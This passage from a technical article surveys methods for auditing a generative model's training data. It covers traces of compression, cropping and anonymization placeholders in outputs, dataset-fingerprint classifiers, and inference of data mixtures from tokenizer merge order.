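Each version would need several training runs. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) reports that a classifier can tell apart the outputs of GANs that share an architecture and training set and differ only in their random starting values. With only one run per version, a difference between models may therefore have nothing to do with their data. The same problem affects a preliminary result in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018), where one architecture trained on different datasets left clearly different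 fingerprints.

Few auditors can afford to retrain a large generator, and outsiders can't if the architecture is secret. When the autoencoder is public, they can pass uncompressed photographs through it and look for peaks in the output. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) supports the idea behind this check. It finds that an autoencoder alone changes a real image, and that the change is larger when the image has more fine detail, with a correlation of about 0.94 for both SDXL and FLUX.1.

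Testing the autoencoder alone can mislead in two ways. In the model that *OP4KSR* describes, the grid arose in the part that processes the latents, so this test would have missed it. Developers also train autoencoders on images, so a grid from the autoencoder could have come from JPEGs in that training data.

An auditor who compares a model's output with real photographs also has to put both in the same file format. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) shows that differences in compression and image size distort common tests of detectors for AI-generated images. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector seemed to work better after heavy compression, and traces this to format differences between the real and generated images. An audit could go wrong in the same way if it compared uncompressed outputs with JPEG photographs.

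### Image models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have run this control, or repeated the bedroom comparison, on an image model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest work, *Mi-Ripple*, Chen, Xu and Wang (2026) measured grids in the output of current models in order to remove them, but did not test where the grids came from.

Some of the data came from a public collection in which seven families of models edited one photograph ten times in a row. Five families produced a regularly repeating pattern, in some cases only in the later edits. The last column below shows how much a JPEG picture would have to shrink for its grid to have the same spacing as the pattern.

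| Model | Strongest repeat | Edits showing it (out of 10) | Size a JPEG would have to shrink to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 Fast | 8 pixels, horizontal | 8 and 7 in two sequences | 100% (no shrinking) |
| Qwen 2511 | 6 pixels, horizontal | 10 | 75% |
| Grok Imagine | 5 pixels, vertical | 10, 10 and 9 in three sequences | 62.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5 pixels, horizontal | 6 | 62.5% |
| Flux.2 Max | 5 pixels, vertical | 5 | 62.5% |

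Only Google's Nano Banana 2 Fast has the same grid spacing as JPEG. A JPEG grid should repeat vertically as well as horizontally, and Chen and colleagues list no vertical repeat for this model, but they list only the strongest repeat, so the vertical one may be weaker. The other spacings look more like they come from a model's architecture, although resizing could turn a JPEG grid into any of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that an output's spectrum alone can't show whether a grid comes from the generator, from resizing or from an invisible watermark.

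How an auditor accesses a model can affect the traces in its images as much as the model itself does. Chen and colleagues also tested two services advertised as offering OpenAI's image models, one of them run by their own institution. All 43 images from the institution's service had a grid. With the other service, none of the 20 images at 1280 by 720 pixels had a grid, but all 6 at 1536 by 1024 did. An auditor who compared two models at different resolutions or through different services could easily mistake the effect of either for a difference in training data.

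The absence of a grid is weak evidence too, because a developer can train on compressed images without teaching the model their fine detail. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels. At high noise levels it learns the overall layout of a picture, and at low levels it learns the texture. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) uses low-quality images only at noise levels high enough to hide their defects. The method improved models in tests with images that had been deliberately blurred or compressed with JPEG. A model trained this way could learn from millions of JPEGs and still produce no grid, though the method was designed to improve image quality, not to remove traces.

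JPEG AI, a format that compresses images with a neural network, became an international standard in February 2025. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025) warn in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* that its artifacts are easy to confuse with those of AI-generated images. If websites adopt the format, auditors will find it even harder to tell which artifacts a model learned from compressed data and which its own architecture added.

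### What resizing leaves

Software shrinks an image by merging many pixels into one, and programs do this differently. Parmar and colleagues show that the image library PIL averages over a wider area the more it shrinks a picture, which keeps edges smooth. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow do not do this by default, so edges come out jagged and fine textures can turn into false patterns. If a developer prepares the training images this way, the model learns the jagged edges too. An auditor who recognized them could perhaps infer which kind of software the developer used, but not where the photographs came from.

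Resizing can also remove fine detail. It smoothed the images in FFHQ, a widely used collection of portraits. Corvi and colleagues found that FFHQ's spectrum is hard to distinguish from those of some generators, which often produce too little fine detail anyway. Soft output is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on smoothed images.

Compression and resizing also seem to explain only a small part of the difference between corpora. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a classifier to tell which of three large corpora (YFCC100M, CC12M and DataComp-1B) an image came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When they passed all the images through an autoencoder, which should weaken traces of compression and resolution, accuracy fell only to 77.4%. A classifier given only the outlines of objects still reached 73.2%,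 so most of the difference probably lies in what the pictures show.

The same researchers trained a separate diffusion model on each corpus and found that a classifier could tell the three models' outputs apart 77.6% of the time. They conclude that a model inherits characteristics of its corpus. That is plausible, but GANs trained on identical data can also be told apart, and the experiment had only one model per corpus, so the differences could come from the training runs instead. Training the classifier on the real images and testing it on the generated ones would be a better test, because it could then succeed only by using features that the models had learned from the data.

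### Image encoders can detect processing

Visual encoders are AI systems that turn pictures into embeddings instead of generating pictures. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders to find out how much information an embedding contains about an image's processing. They took photographs from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a wildlife collection, and processed them in known ways, such as with six levels of JPEG compression and three amounts of sharpening. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the embedding alone.

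The best results came from contrastive vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures with their captions. On ImageNet, these models exceeded 80% accuracy in identifying JPEG compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing. Guessing would give about 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify, but the best models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Encoders trained without captions or labels generally did worst.

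Ramos and colleagues think the explanation is augmentation, the practice of randomly altering images during training. Encoders that learn from images alone are trained on pictures with drastically changed colors and shapes, which teaches them to ignore such details. Vision-language models usually get much weaker augmentation. When the researchers trained a vision-language model with and without strong augmentation, the strongly augmented version kept less information about processing. But they say they can't pinpoint the cause for existing models, because many were trained on private data with undisclosed methods.

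These results don't identify training data, because the researchers chose the compression and applied it to the test images themselves. The classifier's success shows only that the encoder is sensitive to how its input was processed. An encoder trained entirely on uncompressed images might do just as well. Mandelli and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in networks that they trained to recognize camera models. The networks' accuracy was above 0.88 in most conditions, but at most 0.71 when they were trained on patches aligned with the JPEG grid and tested on unaligned ones.

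An auditor could still use an encoder to examine a generator's outputs. A classifier like the one Ramos and colleagues trained could estimate which level of compression those outputs most resemble. This would be evidence about the outputs, and all the doubts about decoders and file formats would still apply.

### Cut-off heads and aligned faces

The traces of cropping are much easier to see. Podell and colleagues noticed cats with missing heads in the output of earlier Stable Diffusion models, and random cropping could cause them. Suppose a developer shrinks a tall photograph to 512 by 768 pixels and cuts a 512-pixel square from it at a random height. The square can start anywhere from 0 to 256 pixels below the top. If the cat's ears begin 40 pixels from the top, about 84% of the possible squares cut off at least part of them. The caption still mentions a cat, so the model learns to associate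 the word with pictures that often lack the top of the head.

SDXL's crop conditioning prevents cropped training pictures from causing missing heads in generated ones. During training, the model is given each crop's distance from the top and left edges of the original picture. Someone with the weights can generate the same prompt with the top distance set to 0 and to 256. More missing heads at 256 would show that the model had learned from cropped pictures.

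That result would be good evidence about the pipeline but almost none about the source, because the developer's program crops pictures from every source in the same way. Cropping could point to a source if an online shop had cut all its product photographs to the same unusual frame, but the auditor would then have to show that other shops do not use that frame. Whole heads also show little, because a developer may have used crop conditioning or avoided cropping.

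Face generators can reproduce the alignment of their training photos. Software located the eyes and mouth in each portrait in the FFHQ dataset, then rotated, scaled and cropped the picture so that these features fell in nearly the same place every time. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, two GANs trained on FFHQ, learned this arrangement. An auditor can see it by averaging a few hundred of their outputs. The hair and background blur together, but the eyes remain recognizable because they hardly move from one picture to the next.

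Eyes that appear in the same position in every generated image are strong evidence that the model trained on aligned portraits, since faces in ordinary photographs vary in size and position. They are much weaker evidence that it trained on FFHQ, because the alignment software is public and developers often apply it to other photographs to make them work with models trained on FFHQ. A model trained on those photographs can also generate faces with the eyes in FFHQ's positions.

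## What does anonymization leave behind?

Anonymization can leave a much more specific mark than cropping or compression. A corpus builder who removes an email address usually replaces it with a *placeholder*, a fixed string or shape that shows something is missing. There is no standard placeholder, so builders choose their own, and a program then inserts it thousands of times. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token corpus, has one of the oddest. It replaces email addresses with `|||EMAIL_ADDRESS|||` and treats phone numbers and IP addresses the same way.

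Dolma's placeholder could identify the corpus but not the source, because the builders applied the same rules to web pages, Reddit posts and code from GitHub. This is almost the reverse of a stock agency's logo, which identifies only the source.

### Which placeholders are specific to one corpus?

The most useful placeholders are ones that nobody would write for another reason. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) uses 102 notes on intensive-care patients, in which 17 Dutch tags in angle brackets, such as "feestdag" for a holiday, replace personal details. If a model produced several of these tags, it was almost certainly trained on notes with the same tagging. But the notes contain only 107,110 words, and less than 1% of those were personal details, so a large model might never learn the tags.

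Sometimes anonymization replaces each email address with a different string, and only the pattern repeats. *CIDR* (2026), a corpus of industrial source code, replaces programmers' email addresses in the version history with "author_", an identifier that differs between authors, and "@example.invalid". *SantaCoder* (2023) describes a simpler pattern of five random characters followed by "@example.com". A model would probably learn the pattern and fill in new characters, so an auditor should search for the pattern rather than any one address. CIDR's pattern is more specific to anonymized data, because programmers often write example.com addresses themselves. The people who labeled personal data for *StarCoder* (2023) had to distinguish confidential details from placeholders that programmers had written.

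LMSYS-Chat-1M, a corpus of one million conversations with 25 chatbots, has placeholders such as NAME_1 and NAME_2 where names are missing. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) say they tried to remove conversations containing personal information and otherwise left the text raw. But the released conversations are full of these placeholders, so an auditor should look at the data as well as its description.

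Other anonymizers could easily have used NAME_1 too, but this one made mistakes that would be harder to explain by chance if a model repeated them. In one conversation, a chatbot from UC Berkeley says that its developers called it NAME_1. In another, a court case against Austria appears as "Commission v NAME_1", apparently because the anonymizer treated the country as a person. A model that introduced itself as NAME_1 would be much better evidence of training on this data than one that used the string in a story.

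Names are missing from a large share of these conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) started with about 780,000 English conversations and kept about 500,000 after excluding those that contained redacted names or that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. Zheng and colleagues count only 54,427 flagged conversations in the whole corpus, so at least 225,000 of the English conversations, more than a quarter, must have contained a redacted name. Each conversation comes with a redaction flag, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), so an auditor could get the exact figure.

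The gaps that anonymization leaves in medical notes are often plainer. MIMIC is a family of corpora from a hospital in Boston, and its placeholders differ between releases. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) mentions bracketed placeholders, *RadGraph* (2021) describes three underscores in the chest X-ray reports, and *CURA* (2026) describes long runs of underscores in the newer discharge summaries. Underscores alone prove very little, since blank forms have them too. They would be stronger evidence of MIMIC in the middle of a generated discharge summary, and evidence of MIMIC would also point to the hospital as the source. The model could still have learned the underscores from another corpus, such as RadGraph's, which includes labels for 220,763 of the X-ray reports.

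The table ranks the main schemes from most to least specific. The order is based on a judgment, not a count, of how many other explanations each scheme's traces could have.

| Corpus | What replaces the information | Other places a model could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* | EMAIL_ADDRESS between triple vertical bars | Almost none, apart from text about Dolma |
| Dutch clinical notes | 17 Dutch tags in angle brackets | Other Dutch notes with the same tags |
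| *CIDR* | "author_", a code and "@example.invalid" | Few, since people rarely use this ending |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | NAME_1, NAME_2 | Other anonymized text, templates, code |
| SantaCoder's data | Five random characters and "@example.com" | Ordinary programming examples |
| MIMIC-IV | Underscores | Forms, quizzes, worksheets |

Even a known anonymization scheme may not help identify a model's training data, as two other cases show. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) replaces eight kinds of personal data, from passport numbers to street addresses, with a placeholder too generic to show who used it. The public version of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web corpus, contains fixed substitute email addresses. But *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) says that the builders anonymized addresses "for the public release", which suggests that they also have a version without the substitutes. A model trained on that version would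 not reproduce the substitute addresses.

Some anonymizers insert realistic false names instead, which leaves no placeholder to find.

### Do trained models write placeholders?

There is good evidence that a language model can learn a short string from a few repetitions. For *Privacy-Preserving Instructions*, the researchers made up six instructions, each with a fake phone number or address. They added two of them once, two 10 times and two 100 times to the data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They then generated 100,000 instructions without a prompt. The output contained neither of the fake details added once, one of the two added 10 times, and both of those added 100 times.

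The training set had about 180,000 instructions, so even 100 copies were less than 0.06% of it. This suggests a model fine-tuned on LMSYS-Chat-1M would learn NAME_1 easily. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers repeated whole instructions word for word, while a placeholder appears in many different sentences.

They also tried *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one example can influence the model. None of the fake details then appeared, even those added 100 times. Differential privacy should be less effective against a placeholder, because thousands of examples share it.

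An auditor's chance of finding a placeholder depends heavily on how common it is. If a model's outputs matched its training data, an auditor testing a model trained only on the English LMSYS conversations would need about 9 generated conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a redacted name. Dolma's builders dropped pages with six or more pieces of personal data, and only 0.02% of its web pages contain placeholders, so the auditor would need about 15,000 generated pages. The most specific placeholder in the table is therefore also one of the hardest to find. Prompts that lead up to contact details should make placeholders much more likely to appear.

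Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough use of placeholders in training, in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. To get models that rely on the text they are given instead of remembered facts, they replaced names of people, places, organizations and so on with numbered tags such as PERSON184, then trained models from scratch on up to 20 billion tokens of the result. Their software missed an estimated 10–13% of the names. They also trained a counterpart to each model, with the same architecture and settings, on the original text.

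The models could write the tags, since the researchers converted tags in the answers back into names. But the questions also contained tags, so the answers don't show what the models would write when given no tags. The researchers also tried ordinary questions, and accuracy on a fact-checking test fell only from 93.8% to 89.6%, but they didn't measure how often tags appeared. A simple way to find out would be to give both twins the same ordinary openings and count the tags.

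The anonymization did leave a measurable gap in the models' knowledge. On questions without any accompanying text, one of the models trained on anonymized data averaged 2.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for its twin. An auditor who found a model that read well but knew almost nothing about named people could suspect that its training data had been anonymized, but this would not be evidence of where the data came from.

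A clinical model trained on raw MIMIC-IV notes would probably fill its own notes with underscores, but this is still a prediction. CURA removed the long runs of underscores before training, so its models can't be used to test it.

Users' reports are even weaker evidence. In *AI replying with [Your Name]*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 1.5 Pro occasionally writes "[Your Name]" or "[Your Store Name]" to customers, despite instructions not to use placeholders. This is an anecdote, and the placeholders probably have nothing to do with anonymization, since letter templates are full of them and chatbots write them too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, a chatbot asked for a performance review wrote "[Employee Name]" where the name should go.

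### Placeholders that come from the prompt

A placeholder that the model copied from its prompt is no evidence about its training data. Language models continue patterns in the prompt, and any capable model can repeat a string that was not in its training data.

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) asked a model which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, but their software had replaced "Europe" with a numbered location tag. The model repeated the tag and then gave the country as COUNTRY NAME in angle brackets, a placeholder that was not in the question.

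The invented placeholder is weak evidence of what was in the training data, because the model had already seen in the question that names in this text look like tags, and the label is generic enough to come from any template. At most, the answer shows that the model had learned what placeholders look like. It is also a single example, so we can't estimate a rate from it.

An auditor may not be able to see the whole prompt, because a company can add hidden instructions or run customers' messages through an anonymizer before the model receives them. If someone types a real name into such a service and gets NAME_1 back, the anonymizer is a more likely explanation than training on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

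### Blurred faces and masked scans

Anonymized images have placeholders too. Google blurs faces and number plates in Street View, and builders of driving datasets often do the same. Hospitals black out the patient details that some scanners print on the image. If enough training images have these marks, a generator should learn them for the same reason that video models learned Shutterstock's logo, though this is an inference by analogy rather than a measured result.

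Blur would be hard to interpret in any case. Cameras blur things that move or are out of focus, and generators often draw small faces badly. If the decoder enlarges by a factor of 8, a distant face 24 pixels wide is only three positions across in the latent and may come out smudged whatever the training data looked like. A large face in the foreground would be a better test. If the collar and hair were sharp but the face was a smooth oval, poor focus probably wouldn't be the cause. The auditor would still have to rule out the possibility that the service blurs faces after generating them.

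Black boxes on medical scans are easier to recognize, but they may identify the machine rather than the hospital. An ultrasound machine prints the patient's name in the same place each time, so the position of the box covering it could reflect the machine's layout, and many hospitals own the same machine. X-rays also have black borders where the equipment narrowed the beam, and a careless auditor could count those as masks.

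The control for JPEG grids would also work here. An auditor could train the same generator architecture separately on street photographs with and without blurred faces, or on scans with and without boxes.

### How to test for a placeholder

An auditor who suspects that a developer trained a language model on Dolma should test the model with prompts that have a natural place for an email address, such as "For bookings, write to our office at", and contain nothing that resembles a placeholder. The auditor should also decide which string to look for before generating any text. Otherwise, any odd string in the output could look like a discovery.

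Dolma's documentation is on the web, so a model could have learned the placeholder from a page that explains it. The placeholder would suggest training on anonymized text if the model wrote it after "our office at", but it would be little evidence of that in an explanation of anonymization.

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions* shows one way to use probabilities if the interface returns them. The researchers ranked each fake phone number or address against 10,000 alternatives in the same sentence by how well the model predicted each one. Of the two details added only once, the better-ranked one came 50th, although neither ever appeared in the generated text. By chance, the better of two ranks would be that high only about 1% of the time.

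A placeholder needs an extra control because nobody chose it at random. EMAIL_ADDRESS is a natural label, so it would probably beat made-up rivals in a model that had never seen Dolma. The auditor should therefore measure the same preference in a comparison model whose training data is public and doesn't include Dolma:

preference = P(Dolma's placeholder) / P(rival placeholder).

Suppose the suspected model gives Dolma's placeholder a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a rival placeholder 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 100. If the comparison model gives them 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200,000, its ratio is 4. The suspected model's preference for Dolma's placeholder is 25 times as strong, and how natural the placeholder sounds can't easily explain the difference. The rivals should include other corpora's real placeholders as well as invented ones, because a model that favors all the real ones may have been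 trained on a lot of anonymized text from other sources.

The auditor also needs a model known to have trained on Dolma, such as one of the first OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. If the test doesn't detect the placeholder there, a negative result for the suspected model is uninformative. Measuring how often the test raises a false alarm takes more than a handful of models trained without Dolma. Even if the test raised no false alarms on 20 such models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

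## What do text extraction, filtering and tokenization leave in language models?

Placeholders are easy to recognize but often rare. Text extraction and filtering affect every document in a corpus, so an auditor could in principle find traces of them in any large sample of a model's output. Most of these traces are too subtle for a reader to notice, so the auditor trains a classifier to tell one corpus from another. The statistical features that let the classifier distinguish a corpus are called its *dataset fingerprint*.

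### Seven corpora from one archive

The main evidence comes from Mansour and Heckel, who studied seven English corpora: C4, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, RefinedWeb, RedPajama-V2, DCLM-Baseline and the web pages in Dolma. All seven come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their builders prepared them in similar ways. They used a program to extract the text from each page, then applied simple rules to discard unwanted texts, such as very short ones or ones with curly brackets, which suggest computer code. They also removed duplicates, and some used a model to select the best of what remained.

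Mansour and Heckel trained their classifier, a small language model with 160 million parameters, on 160 million tokens each from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. It picked the right corpus for 74.8% of new texts, against 33.3% for guessing. When it chose only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 87.4% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who tried the same choice after looking at some examples averaged 63%. The classifier had seen far more examples, but an auditor can't expect to tell these corpora apart by reading samples.

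Longer samples are much easier to classify. When the researchers joined several texts from the same corpus into samples of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on the three corpora rose from 74.8% to 95.2%. An auditor could join a model's outputs in the same way, but only if the model was trained on a single corpus, because otherwise the joined samples would mix texts from different corpora.

The corpora also differ in age, which has nothing to do with processing. C4 contains pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019, while Dolma's web pages date from 2020 to 2023. A classifier could use mentions of recent events to tell them apart. But this pair was the hardest to separate, at 69.4%, so age is probably not the main reason the classifier works. Running two pipelines on the same pages would show whether a classifier can tell their outputs apart without any difference in age.

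### Where the differences come from

DCLM-Baseline is the easiest corpus to recognize. The classifier separated it from each of the other six with at least 97% accuracy. Its builders extracted the text with resiliparse, a program that very often puts a blank line between sentences. FineWeb-Edu's fingerprint comes more from filtering. The builders of FineWeb-Edu selected educational texts from FineWeb, so much of the corpus is about science and education.

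The classifier distinguished FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb 78.1% of the time, even though FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. An article on dinosaurs could come from either corpus, but such articles make up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu. This kind of fingerprint consists of differences in how common each type of text is, so no single text can show which corpus it came from.

Mansour and Heckel changed texts from C4 and FineWeb in several ways and trained a new classifier each time to find out what distinguishes the two datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the rewriting.

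| Version of the texts | Accuracy (guessing is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Originals | 87.4% |
| Sentence-by-sentence rewrites in the same format | 83.2% |
| Freer rewrites | 79.5% |
| Rewrites with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Originals without line breaks, list markers or extra spaces | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting matters a lot, because removing it from the originals lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Accuracy was still well above 50% without it, so formatting is only part of the fingerprint. The result for word counts shows that vocabulary alone also gives some information.

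The 66.0% is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to avoid formatting in those rewrites, but it also shortened the texts. FineWeb texts fell from an average of 621 tokens to 489, and shorter texts are harder to classify. Each classifier was also trained on rewritten texts from both corpora, so an auditor with only the originals would probably do worse against a developer who had rewritten its data.

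### Does a trained model reproduce the fingerprint?

The image experiment by Zeng, Yin and Liu couldn't settle this. Mansour and Heckel ran the better test by training a classifier only on original texts and then trying it on model-generated texts.

One experiment used three models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu. Each model generated 8,192 texts from single-token prompts. The classifier matched 89.15% of these texts to the right corpus, close to its 89.76% accuracy on original texts. This is strong evidence that the models learned the distinguishing features of their training data.

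An auditor would face a harder problem, because the classifier had only three corpora to choose from and each model had trained on one of them. If an unknown model had trained on a different corpus, the classifier would still assign its texts to whichever of the three they most resembled. A developer that ran resiliparse on its own collection of web pages might produce a model that looks like DCLM-7B. The fingerprint is therefore primarily evidence of a kind of processing, and is evidence of a particular corpus only if the auditor can rule out similar pipelines. It provides very little information about sources, because all the corpora draw on the same archive.

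Further training weakens the fingerprint but doesn't remove it. A classifier was 99.0% accurate on original texts from RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and 97.4% accurate on texts generated by Falcon-7B and DCLM-7B. Its accuracy fell to 89.1% on texts from versions of the two models that their developers had trained further to follow instructions.

Many auditors will have access only to an instruction-following model and may not know which corpora to test. Mansour and Heckel compared such models with each other instead. They gave seven models the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection of synthetic training data, and trained classifiers to tell the models' answers apart. The classifiers worked reasonably well for every pair except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where a small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time and a much larger one was wrong 30% of the time.

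The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to these prompts. Two findings support this. The two models' answers were much easier to tell apart on prompts from two other collections, which would be odd if the models were simply alike. And when the researchers trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, a classifier's accuracy in telling Qwen's answers from GPT-4o's fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. But DeepSeek could instead have used the answers published with OpenHermes, or similar answers from elsewhere. The result justifies asking DeepSeek about its data but doesn't prove what the company used.

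### Estimating a mixture

Most large models train on several corpora, so an auditor may want to know the share of each. Mansour and Heckel's estimates for two models with known mixtures were mostly close, as described earlier. In another test, they gave their classifier seven possible sources for a model trained on only four. The classifier assigned almost none of the outputs to arXiv (a site for scientific papers) or Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), which the model had not trained on. It wrongly assigned some to C4, the same confusion as in the earlier estimates.

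These estimates are simple counts of the classifier's labels. An auditor can improve on them by correcting for the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier recognizes texts from each of two sources, A and B, 88% of the time, and labels 60% of a model's outputs as A. Some of those outputs are really B texts with the wrong label. If *s* is the true share of A, then

0.88 · *s* + 0.12 · (1 − *s*) = 0.60,

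which gives

*s* = (0.60 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12) ≈ 0.63.

The corrected share of A is about 63%. With more than two sources, the auditor needs a table showing how often the classifier assigns each label to texts from each source, and then solves one equation per source.

The correction also widens the margin of error. With 2,048 outputs, the margin is about 2 percentage points for the uncorrected 60% and about 3 for the corrected 63%. If the classifier were right only 60% of the time, the corrected margin would grow to about 11 points. Sources that the classifier often confuses, such as C4 and other web pages, are therefore hard to separate even after correction.

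The 88% must also hold for generated text. If the true figure for the model's outputs were 80%, the corrected share would be 67%. The auditor can't measure this figure on the suspected model, but could measure it on open models known to have trained on one corpus, such as Falcon-7B.

Mansour and Heckel point out a more basic limit when two corpora contain the same sources in different proportions. Suppose corpus X is 70% news and 30% forum posts, and corpus Y is the reverse. Even a classifier that recognized news perfectly could do no better than guess X for every news text, and it would be wrong 30% of the time. A better classifier couldn't reduce this error, because the news texts in the two corpora are the same kind of text.

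An auditor who knows that the model trained on either X or Y alone can generate more outputs and use the share of news to tell which. More outputs don't help if the model could have trained on both, because equal amounts of X and Y would give half news and half forum posts, and so would a third corpus split evenly between news and forum posts.

When an interface returns probabilities, an auditor can also compare corpora using *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The auditor should compare several models on the same texts, because a model's perplexity is not necessarily lowest on its own training corpus. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on FineWeb and found a perplexity of 34.4 on new FineWeb texts but only 28.9 on FineWeb-Edu, presumably because educational texts are more predictable. Among the models trained on a single corpus, however, the one trained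 on FineWeb predicted FineWeb best.

### What the order of merges reveals

An auditor can learn something about a model's training data without using the model, by examining its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model secret, so that customers can estimate what their queries will cost.

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which for English are mostly single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. For example, it may merge "th" and "e" into "the". The finished tokenizer includes the merges in order, so it records which pair was most frequent at each step.

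Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to work out what kinds of text a tokenizer was trained on. Suppose that at some step one pair occurs 10 times per 10,000 characters in English and twice in computer code, while another pair occurs 4 times in English and 12 times in code. If the program merged the second pair first, that pair must have been at least as common in the whole sample. With *e* as the share of English,

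4*e* + 12(1 − *e*) ≥ 10*e* + 2(1 − *e*),

so English made up at most 62.5% of the sample. Another merge might show that it made up at least 50%. Thousands of merges together leave very little room for error.

In practice, the auditor has to count pairs in other text of the same kinds, and the counts won't fit every merge exactly. The method therefore finds the mixture that best fits the merges overall. Hayase and colleagues tested it on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was roughly 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and about 1.3 points for mixtures of web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia, which share more vocabulary than the languages do.

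Those tests were easier than they could have been, because the text used for counting came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text. When the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to about 1.7. The method is still accurate enough to estimate a major language's share, but not to detect a small source.

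The researchers then applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. They estimated that code made up about 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for the tokenizer used by early Claude models. The method needs sample text for every category, so an auditor can use it to estimate the share of books but not to discover an unexpected source.

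*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frequency of individual tokens from their numbers in the vocabulary. Tokens are numbered roughly in the order they were created, and common tokens usually come early. The researchers learned the relationship between number and frequency from known corpora and applied it to the tokenizer of SmolLM, whose developers also released the training data. Their frequency estimates were off by about 5.7% on average. They also estimated the shares of the three parts of the data, with an average error of about 6%, compared with 9.1% for Hayase and colleagues' method.

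### Tokenizer data is not always model data

A developer can train a tokenizer and its model on different collections of text. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train the tokenizer of Meta's first Llama model, while Meta reported that books were 4.5% of the model's training data. The researchers suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, with more books because books use more standard vocabulary.

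Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer starts with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so only the last 27,744 merges are evidence about Meta's own choices. OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model, which was trained on a corpus called the Pile. An auditor who looked only at OLMo's tokenizer would find evidence of the Pile, although the first OLMo models were trained on a different corpus, Dolma.

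One company may use the same vocabulary for very different models. The tokenizer for OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to their model card. OpenAI trained them only on text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The shared vocabulary can't show how this data differed from GPT-4o's.

### What odd tokens suggest

A vocabulary sometimes contains tokens that no developer would have chosen. A long phrase can become a single token only if it was very common in the tokenizer's training text, so an unwanted phrase in the vocabulary can reveal material that the developer failed to filter out.

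*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. One version of the paper reports that more than 23% of them relate to pornography or online gambling, and another reports more than 40%, so the exact share is uncertain. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no such tokens. These tokens suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4o's tokenizer on a lot of Chinese spam.

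The spam could have come from sites other than gambling or pornography sites. In mC4, a multilingual public web corpus, the researchers found a Chinese news page that repeated one gambling phrase 67 times, above and below ordinary news. A corpus builder could therefore collect gambling phrases from a news site, and the resulting token would identify the spam but not the site that carried it.

The researchers also used token numbers to estimate that pages related to one adult-film performer make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure because the company hasn't released the data. Token numbers are also evidence about the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's.

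The model's behavior suggests that the difference could matter. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the spam-related ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated every token of both kinds. They suspect that GPT-4o's training data included the spam in the first stage but not in later ones. OpenAI could also have trained the tokenizer on unfiltered text and then removed much of the spam before training the model.

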